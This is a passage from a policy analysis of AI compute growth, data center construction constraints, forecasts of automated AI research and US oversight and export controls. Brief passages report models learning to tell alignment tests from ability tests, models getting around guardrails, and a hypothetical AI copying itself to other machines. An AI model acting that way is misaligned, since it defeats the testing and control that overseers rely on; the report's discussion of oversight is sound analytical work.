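*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about METR's updated measurements, estimates that the time horizon of recent models doubles about every 3.5 months, rather than every seven. That raises its growth from 3.3-fold to roughly 10-fold a year, with no matching jump in compute growth, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between the two.

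One explanation is that developers moved compute to a stage of training that had been short of it. A commenter in the forum thread *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* pointed out that spending on reinforcement learning had been rapidly catching up with spending on pretraining. Once it catches up, the gain stops, having moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation, since progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time developers began training models to reason at length. Progress on the fourth did not speed up, perhaps because that measure allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning had not targeted.

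More recent data come from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), published the company's record of this loss, measured on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the 13 models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop in loss requires multiplying the compute, so one would have expected a slowdown.

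How much of this comes from AI speeding up its own development is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare chips in quick succession. The earlier record partly supports this. As Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so "seven times faster" compares the new pace with a near standstill. Mowshowitz also passed on the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend is a measurement artifact, but doubts it.

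Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The reverse may be happening now, with loss changing more than capability. The Swedish site Techkoll reported that OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend but two capability indexes show no matching break (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

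If AI is now doing much of the research, slower compute growth would delay AI progress less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated, though it would still cause some delay because the AI systems doing the research also need chips. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

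Forecasts of this kind change a lot. In February 2026 a simplified version of the same group's model, listed in METR's *Notes*, put 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. That month two of the forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that figure to about 75 percent. Not counting any help from AI, they expected growth in training compute to slow, and progress to slow with it.

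Much of the disagreement is about how much effective compute it would take to automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways to set this amount in the group's model: from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up engineers, and from revenue. They call the time-horizon method serviceable but see huge weaknesses in it, partly because they doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

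The date matters for the federal program because data centers take years to build. The Abilene site took about two years, so a site that breaks ground in late 2026 would probably run its first large training jobs in 2028. If the 2027 forecast is right, data centers on federal land will come too late to affect when AI begins to automate AI research, though they could still affect how fast AI advances afterward. If the 2032 forecast is closer, the buildout has several years to shift the date.

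### What extra time would buy

Some safety work has to happen in sequence, and extra chips do little to speed it up. For example, researchers find a flaw in a test, design a better one, and try it on the next model. METR's researchers found in November 2026 that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from ability tests, often because the setting looks fake. Extra compute would let testers run more of the same tests but wouldn't make them more convincing. Extra chips also don't speed up legislation or treaty negotiations.

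Calendar time helps most when developers commit to using it. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to push loss below a set limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published the company's loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

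Other safety work does need compute. Monitors that check for misbehavior have to run alongside the models they watch, and researchers who study the internals of the largest models need enough hardware to run them. But new chips are divided among uses the same way as existing ones. If 64 percent go to capabilities and 4 percent to other research, as in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, every new chip for other research comes with 16 for capabilities.

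Their example of a reallocated budget cuts capabilities research to 19 percent and raises safety research to 11 percent, which nearly triples the compute available for safety without new chips. To get the same increase at the old shares, a developer would need 2.75 times as much total compute, which takes about nine months if hardware grows 4-fold a year. Its capabilities research would also grow 2.75-fold. The shares are illustrative and don't measure any company's budget, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. Still, the argument that the buildout helps safety by relieving a chip shortage depends on some rule or promise about who gets the chips.

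Most of the compute freed in the reallocated budget still goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year their plan would gain to establish a more durable regime.

### The overhang objection

People who oppose slowing down often argue that a pause would gain no real time because developers would catch up all at once. Suppose every developer stops training stronger models for a year while construction and research continue. In the illustrative case, they end the year with four times the hardware and methods three times as good, neither yet used to train a stronger model. As soon as the pause ends, someone can train a model with 12 times the effective compute of the last one. Safety researchers would then face all at once changes that would otherwise have come gradually.

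If gw is right, something like this has already happened by accident at OpenAI, where two years of poor pretraining left research and chips unused, and loss then fell quickly within months.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply most directly to the overhang argument in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more damage than the earlier delay did good. The jump in progress may also never come if the limits last or regulators lift them gradually. They add that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves something unused. For example, a company that moves compute out of capabilities research can move it back, and one that delays a release still has the stronger model in-house. They do take the problem seriously for algorithms, because someone could steal or leak methods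 that a developer has found but not used. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.

Slower construction mostly avoids the problem. If hardware stops growing for a year while training continues, developers use each better method as they find it, and no data center stands idle. When building resumes at the old rate, developers have a quarter of the hardware they would otherwise have had, which in the illustrative case leaves a lasting delay of nearly seven months. They could close some of that gap with money, land and chips saved up in the meantime, but not immediately, because large sites take a long time to build.

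### Proposals to halt construction

Compute growth may slow without any national law. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that by August 2026 local governments in many places had imposed moratoriums on data centers, and power shortages were delaying other projects. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes the slowdown more to the market than to politics, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus think slower building would push developers toward useful applications.

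The best-known proposal for a deliberate halt is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Senate text covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts. At 3.9 kilowatts per chip, 20 megawatts is enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, a small fraction of a frontier site. Existing data centers could keep running but could not expand or upgrade, and construction already under way would have to stop.

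Building could resume only after Congress passed laws that meet a long list of goals, and one of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The safety item on the list is federal review and approval of AI products before release. A strict licensing law for frontier models would not be enough to lift the halt, because the list also requires policies to prevent job losses and to share AI's profits with the public. New data centers would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, win local consent, create union jobs and take no government subsidy. The subsidy condition would rule out the loans and grants that Executive Order 14318 offers.

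In the illustrative case, a complete stop in hardware growth would lengthen the time to a 100-fold gain from 1.85 years to about 4.2 years, or longer if algorithmic progress depends on chips. The bill would cause a smaller delay. It would leave running chips in place, so developers could shift compute from customers to research. It would not stop construction in other countries, although its export ban would make that harder. AI-driven research could also keep improving algorithms on the remaining chips.

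The sponsors present the bill partly as a safety measure. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office calls it a "reasonable pause" to protect humanity, and Sanders says that Congress is far behind in understanding what AI is doing. The bill's findings quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. But six of the ten warnings quoted in the findings are about AI replacing workers, which helps explain why the conditions for ending the halt go so far beyond safety.

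For people worried about the pace of AI development, a halt to construction has the practical advantage of being easy to check, since anyone can see whether cranes are moving. Larsen and Dean's plan, by contrast, requires each developer to log every job on its chips, separate capabilities work from everything else, and let an independent auditor verify the result. Companies that cannot build would also have a strong reason to ask Congress for the safety law they now resist.

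Other people who want more oversight of AI think a halt is the wrong way to get it. Turner Lee and West make that case in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and want governments to hold the companies accountable. The bill treats a site used to answer customers' questions the same as one used to train the next frontier model, and it sets no rule for how developers use the chips they have. If chips became scarce, a company under competitive pressure might well protect its capabilities research first. A future Congress could also repeal the moratorium without passing any safety law, and the moratorium would then have achieved only a delay.

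The bill's findings cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as open to slowing down or pausing, but both said so on the understanding that other countries would do the same. The bill does not meet that condition, because the American halt would start on the day of enactment whatever other countries did, although the bill's chip export ban does put pressure on them.

The Indianapolis television station WRTV reported in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) that neither chamber looked likely to take up the bill when it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it in a Congress with more Democrats. According to MacCarthy and Klaus, the backlash against data centers was a crucial part of the party's gains in the midterm elections.

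## What construction data show about the effect of federal action

The forecasts describe how extra compute would affect timelines. How much extra compute the federal program produces depends on what is holding construction back and on what developers would have built without federal help.

### Chips or buildings

AI chips need finished buildings with power to run, so the compute that comes online in a year is limited by whichever is scarcer, chips or powered buildings. Federal land, permits and power lines directly increase only the supply of powered buildings.

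Suppose that factories make enough chips in a year to fill 20 gigawatts of data centers, while developers around the world finish 25 gigawatts. If faster US permits add another 2 gigawatts of data centers, the world still gets 20 gigawatts of new compute, but more of it is in Texas and less is in Norway or Abu Dhabi. If there are instead enough chips for 25 gigawatts and only 20 gigawatts of data centers, the extra 2 gigawatts fill immediately and the world gets 22 gigawatts of new compute.

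The worry about pace applies mainly when power and buildings are scarce. The argument for keeping compute under American law is strongest when chips are scarce, because the program then changes little except where the compute is located.

Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a federal site that wins chips for a frontier developer could speed up frontier training even if the world's total AI compute stays the same. Buyers with finished buildings also bid up the price of chips, which encourages manufacturers to expand, though new factories take years to build.

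### Memory limits the total for now

An AI chip combines processors with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processors and feed them data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint on production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging capacity, and memory became the main constraint. All three memory suppliers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) are effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

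High-bandwidth memory matters more than processors because AI chip designers already use most of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor output. An AI chip designer can therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but it mostly has to take additional high-bandwidth memory from another AI chip designer. Epoch AI infers these volumes partly from company revenue, which adds error, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 12 and 90 percent.

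Some evidence also points to a shortage of buildings. Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026) cites the property firm CBRE's finding that only 1.4 percent of North American data center space was vacant in late 2025, a record low. But low vacancy is weak evidence of a shortage, because a company can lease a hall long before its chips arrive, and a leased hall does not count as vacant even if it is empty.

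### Whether power is the limit

Researchers disagree about how much electricity limits the compute buildout. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, starts from the premise that electricity is the most binding constraint on American compute. Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued in a December 2025 newsletter, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

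*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the most detailed case for a shortage. It forecasts that the United States will add 21 gigawatts of data centers in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030, while the grid will gain barely 15 gigawatts a year of capacity that operators can count on when demand peaks. In its model, spare capacity is already close to zero and turns negative by 2027. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, fell about 6.5 gigawatts short of its reserve target in its auction for 2027–28. New gas plants won't help much before 2028, because gas turbines and the large transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

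By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University estimate that roughly 100 gigawatts of new demand could connect in the near term without new power plants or lines. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis counts what the grid can guarantee in its worst hours, while the Duke estimate is based on large users cutting back in those hours. The grid has spare capacity for most of the year. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether data centers will agree to cut back in the worst hours, which few of them have had to do so far.

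Developers can also avoid the grid by building their own power plants on site. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a plant for a one-gigawatt site at about $5 billion and says that selling access to models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, which looks like a best case. Even so, paying double for the plant would add only about a tenth to Foxconn's $47 billion estimate for the site, and a developer would pay that to open a year sooner. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Some operators also save money by doing without backup generators. This power shortage delays developers and raises their costs, but it doesn't set a firm limit on what they can build.

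Faster federal permitting could shorten some of the delays. In PJM's region, permitting accounted for 29 percent of changes to power projects' milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains for 23 percent. States and counties issue many of those permits, so federal action could address only part of the permitting share.

In 2026, memory limits the world's total compute, while power largely determines which sites can use the chips first. Faster federal permits therefore mostly affect where chips are used. That could change by the time a site permitted today opens, probably in 2028 or later. If memory makers catch up by then and power is as scarce as SemiAnalysis predicts, faster permits for power would increase total compute. If the shortage shifts instead to the most advanced processors, which Epoch AI thinks will become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years,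 the permits would still mostly affect location.

### Money and workers

Some people in the industry think money is the real limit. The Information reported on a panel of AI cloud executives under that heading, noting that the infrastructure to run new chips can take years to finance and build. But after studying Anthropic's buildout, Hutcheson argues in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing is unlikely to be the immediate blocker for frontier compute. Federal loans would therefore matter more to smaller developers than to frontier companies, at least while investors stay enthusiastic.

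The evidence on labor is thin. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl, reports a shortage of 439,000 workers across the whole construction industry. As with turbines, electricians are scarce, so a federal site would draw some of them away from private sites.

### What gets announced and what gets built

Measuring the effect of federal action requires deciding what to count. Mytton (2026) notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an announcement is only a claim on power, land, equipment and political permission. Sightline Climate (2026) tracks large data centers by stage of progress, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds a figure for what opened in 2025. The Texas row shows requests for grid connections from large users, over 87 percent of them data centers, as reported in *Stop Saying Half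 of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

| What the figure covers | Gigawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers announced worldwide since 2024 | 190 | Sightline Climate |
| Of these, due to open in 2026 | at least 16 | Sightline Climate |
| Due in 2026 and under construction early in the year | about 5 | Sightline Climate |
| Opened worldwide in 2025 | nearly 6 | Axios |
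| Requests for grid connections in Texas, April 2026 | more than 410 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| OpenAI's Stargate sites, planned by 2029 | more than 9 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's Stargate sites, operating in April 2026 | 0.3 | Epoch AI |

The Texas requests total almost five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever served. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of this total to be phantom demand, meaning requests from developers who have no land, customers or financing.

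SemiAnalysis also disputes Sightline's count of what is under construction. It finds from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone are building more than 5 gigawatts. Over six months, its forecasts for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites the big cloud companies own and by less than 5 percent for sites they lease. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to investors, so it has a reason to play up their accuracy, but satellite images are better evidence than press releases. Both firms agree that projects without visible construction are a poor guide to what will open.

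Estimates based on satellite images are imprecise too. Epoch AI dates the start of a project from visible land clearing or permits, and usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Its estimates of a building's cooling capacity can be off by a factor of two. By September 2026 its database, described in *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The database tracks power, chips and construction dates, so it is good for measuring how fast companies build but much less useful for identifying which federal permits they used.

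### How much of it is federal

The federal share of capacity already in operation is probably close to zero. Trump signed the order 16 months ago, and the large sites in Epoch AI's data take from just over one year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt (2026). Sites on federal land also need a lease and an environmental review before construction starts.

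Most of the program is still at the stage of offering land. In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for nine bases, with 25-year leases and a deadline of January 18, 2027 (Cook 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). In September the Interior Department told its state land directors to list suitable public land within three days. The newsletter Our Public Lands & Waters, which opposes the plan, says that the Bureau of Land Management has lost nearly half its staff in Trump's second term. The bureau's offices have to process the leases and reviews, so construction may be slow even if the land is listed quickly.

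If all nine Army bases had a one-gigawatt data center by 2030, which would be a remarkable success, they would account for roughly 3.4 percent of the capacity added in the US from 2026 to 2030. This assumes that annual additions climb steadily from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 gigawatts in 2030, as SemiAnalysis expects, for a total of about 260 gigawatts. If that forecast is twice too high, the share would be about 7 percent. A single 10-gigawatt campus on other federal land would more than double the federal share. By the previous section's arithmetic, a 3.4 percent share would mean a gain of about a week, assuming that companies would have built none of that capacity elsewhere and could find the chips to fill it.

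The calculation leaves out the order's effect on projects on private land, which it helps through environmental exclusions, faster reviews and finance. That effect could be larger, since nearly all construction is on private land, but it is harder to measure because the trackers sort projects by size and stage and do not total the capacity that relied on each kind of federal help. Individual cases give some idea of how much a federal permit helps.

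The clearest example is in New Mexico, where Oracle plans a 1.3-gigawatt site for OpenAI. Oracle first applied for state permits to run gas turbines on site, and state regulators ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle then switched to cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state land office refused to let it cross state land. In April 2026, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in May the commission opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who followed Oracle's filings, moved their date for the site's first power from 2027 to 2029.

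A faster federal review might recover part of those two years, but it could not overrule the state land office, and two of the three obstacles were with the state. As long as memory is scarce, the delay also probably reduces the world's compute only slightly, because Oracle's chips can go to another site.

No other country is a good comparison for what would have happened in the United States without the order. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), the United States already had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, two months before Trump signed the order, and its projects moved faster than those in most other countries. China cannot freely buy the best chips, and the Gulf states have different funding and politics. Comparing the United States before and after the order doesn't work much better. Epoch AI finds that the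 record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a trend that started a year before the order. CBRE's count of North American capacity under construction fell by nearly 6 percent in the second half of 2025, just after the order. Neither figure is strong evidence of the order's effect, because the sites they cover started too early for it to affect them. The best test would be to compare federal sites with similar private ones that broke ground in the same year, but too few will be finished before about 2028.

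### Local refusal

Public opposition is the limit on construction that has grown most visibly in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adult citizens that SSRS conducted between June 16 and July 19, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Sixty-one percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. Fourteen percent supported them, and 25 percent had no preference. Majorities of Democrats (69 percent), Republicans (54 percent) and independents (53 percent) were opposed, as were 70 percent of adults under 30, the highest share of any age group.

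An Economist/YouGov poll taken on August 28–31 found nearly the same level of opposition, with 63 percent opposed to a data center in their community and 19 percent in favor. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) also reports that, when asked about the country as a whole, 51 percent called new data centers a bad thing and 20 percent a good thing.

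The level of public opposition to data centers is more certain than its rise. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reports an earlier Economist/YouGov result from June, with 60 percent opposed and 24 percent in favor, so opposition barely moved over the summer in that series. In December 2025, a California Institute of Technology survey of 2,000 registered voters (Clark and Halsey, 2026) found more than 60 percent opposed to local AI data centers. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) gives Gallup's figure of seven in ten. The lowest recent figure is 57 percent, from Rasmussen Reports' November poll, *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. Differences in wording and samples probably explain much of the spread.

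Opposition to data centers does not show that the public wants slower AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points while views of AI's effect on the country stayed the same, and people who use AI heavily oppose data centers about as much as people who never use it. Separately, 68 percent think the government has done too little to regulate AI. A safety law would address that concern but would not necessarily reduce opposition to local data centers. Fortune (2026) reports that only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one.

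Opposition does stop some projects. According to Fortune, the tracking group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents delayed or blocked in the first quarter of 2026. McKinsey's *Powering AI* puts the capacity postponed by community action that quarter at 4 gigawatts. At $47 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion would buy a little under 3 gigawatts, so the two counts roughly agree. Most of the postponed projects were probably not due in 2026, so the 4 gigawatts can't be compared directly with the 21 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to open that year.

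Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that local opposition has removed almost nothing from the 2026 total. By April, lawmakers in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills, and at least four Indiana counties had passed moratoriums, but those counties had no data centers. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, in a state with less than 5 megawatts planned. Most of the defeated projects elsewhere had no equipment on order and no grid agreement.

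That was a fair reading in June, but it may not hold for later years. By August, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Texas matters far more than Maine. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had described developers planning campuses of 5 gigawatts and more there because the state made it easier to get permits for on-site gas plants. A long pause in Texas would delay projects that have substantial funding.

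Opposition this strong may also be limited to the United States. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), based on polling in several countries, calls it a "uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". If local refusal becomes the main obstacle, some developers will look abroad, and the federal program would have more effect than it does now. County officials usually have less say over a military base than over farmland, so a federal site could open where a private one could not. It would still need power lines, pipelines and water from the surrounding area, and in New Mexico the pipeline held up the site.

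## How oversight of compute differs at home and abroad

As long as memory chips are scarce, faster American permits mostly change where new compute goes. The safety case for the federal program then depends on whether officials can oversee chips in Texas better than the same chips in Abu Dhabi.

### The case for American soil

A government has the most power over what sits on its own territory. If federal prosecutors suspect a company in Texas of a crime, they can subpoena its records and question its engineers under oath. Agents with a warrant can search the data center and seize the servers. A judge can order the company to stop a training run. Congress can require inspections, which inspectors can carry out without a foreign government's permission.

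American officials need the host country's cooperation to oversee compute abroad. They can ask for access, threaten to withhold future chips or pressure the American companies involved, but the host can refuse or delay. This matters most in emergencies, such as an AI system copying itself to other machines or thieves downloading a model's weights, when someone would have to cut the connection or the power within hours. An American court could order that at a data center in Abilene, Texas, but American officials could only request it in Abu Dhabi.

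This argument is strongest for a site whose owner, operator and customers are all foreign. It is weaker when an American company trains its model in a foreign building, because the company's staff, money and headquarters are still in the United States. A U.S. court could order OpenAI to halt a training run in Abu Dhabi just as it could in Texas. But Washington would lose the ability to check that the company had obeyed, and to step in if the company or the host had not.

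### What officials can do at home

The most direct oversight of compute that the federal government has planned was a reporting requirement. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, including their safety test results and how they protected the model weights. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) recounts, and the department never finished the rule.

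The testing that survived is voluntary. In August 2024 the federal AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 its testers used that access to find flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them. But CAISI can't force a company to hand over a model, and no federal law requires a company to act on the results. American testers can sometimes examine a foreign model without its developer's consent. They could measure the hacking skills of Kimi K3 because its Chinese developer, Moonshot, had published the weights.

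The administration moved partway back toward testing on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Since trusted partners usually get a model before the public does, officials could see it well ahead of its general release.

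The order has large safety gaps. Its benchmark covers hacking, so a model would not qualify on the grounds that it could help someone make a biological weapon or that it resisted its developer's control. Officials get no power to delay a release if the results are alarming, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a summary for lawmakers, describes the arrangement as an "early look".

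Even this much was contentious inside the administration. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Fudan University's analysis says that early drafts had a longer and stricter review, and that officials such as David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wanted to keep safety reviews from becoming a de facto approval process. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the change of direction partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their guardrails, and partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which proved very good at finding flaws in software.

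Ten days after the order, the government used a far stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that export controls would apply to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, everywhere outside the United States and to every foreign person inside it. According to news reports that Fudan University cites, the department feared that military or intelligence users in countries like China and Russia could acquire the models. The department relied on its authority over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anthropic first responded by disabling the models worldwide and sending technical staff to negotiate their return.

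This is the clearest case of the United States stopping a frontier model, and the location of the servers mattered little. The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company and could not risk breaking American law. The letter restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

States have put more binding duties on AI developers than the federal government has. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws apply wherever a developer's chips are, and neither requires approval before a release. In December 2025, Trump moved to limit such laws by ordering a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making some federal funding conditional on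 states not having "onerous" ones, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

### Who runs the Gulf campuses

The Persian Gulf is the best place to examine oversight abroad, because its governments are buying American chips on a large scale and own much of what they are building. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE), which would be the largest campus of its kind outside the United States.

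The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, and G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. If G42 refused to let American inspectors into the campus, they would be asking for access from a government whose national security adviser controls the company.

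The first phase, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster. In September, Reuters reported that its first 200 megawatts, enough for about 51,000 Rubin chips at 3.9 kilowatts each, were still due to open in 2026. By then war had changed the plan for the rest. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

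Sources told Reuters that the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, with air defenses and some buildings underground. The first phase is expected to go ahead with extra protection, and G42 says work is progressing as planned. The redesign makes sense as a defense against missiles, but it would make oversight harder, because outsiders can count buildings on one campus from satellite images much more easily than they can count underground halls.

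Humain, Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its announcements are much larger than its confirmed projects. In November 2025 Business Recorder reported that Humain planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and to develop data centers with xAI, including one of 500 megawatts. In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) put Humain's target at more than 6 gigawatts and said the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. The expansion Humain agreed with Nvidia in October is 84 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of that target, and 50 of those megawatts are for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name.

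### What the export approvals require

American export law lets the Commerce Department control some goods even after they leave the country. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to certain destinations, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to the license. The table below draws on the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* (November 2025) and *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), and on a July rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the department's new term for AI.

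| Recipient | What Washington approved | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE), November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips or the equivalent | Security and reporting requirements |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia), November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips or the equivalent | Security and reporting requirements |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42, July 2026 | Chips without a license until April 6, 2027 | General rules on end users and end uses |
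| UAE government and eight US companies in the UAE, July 2026 | Chips without a license | General rules on end users and end uses |
| QAI (Qatar's state AI company), November 2026 | Up to 100,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Limits on physical and remote access, customer checks |
| US companies in Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 200,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Limits on physical and remote access, customer checks |

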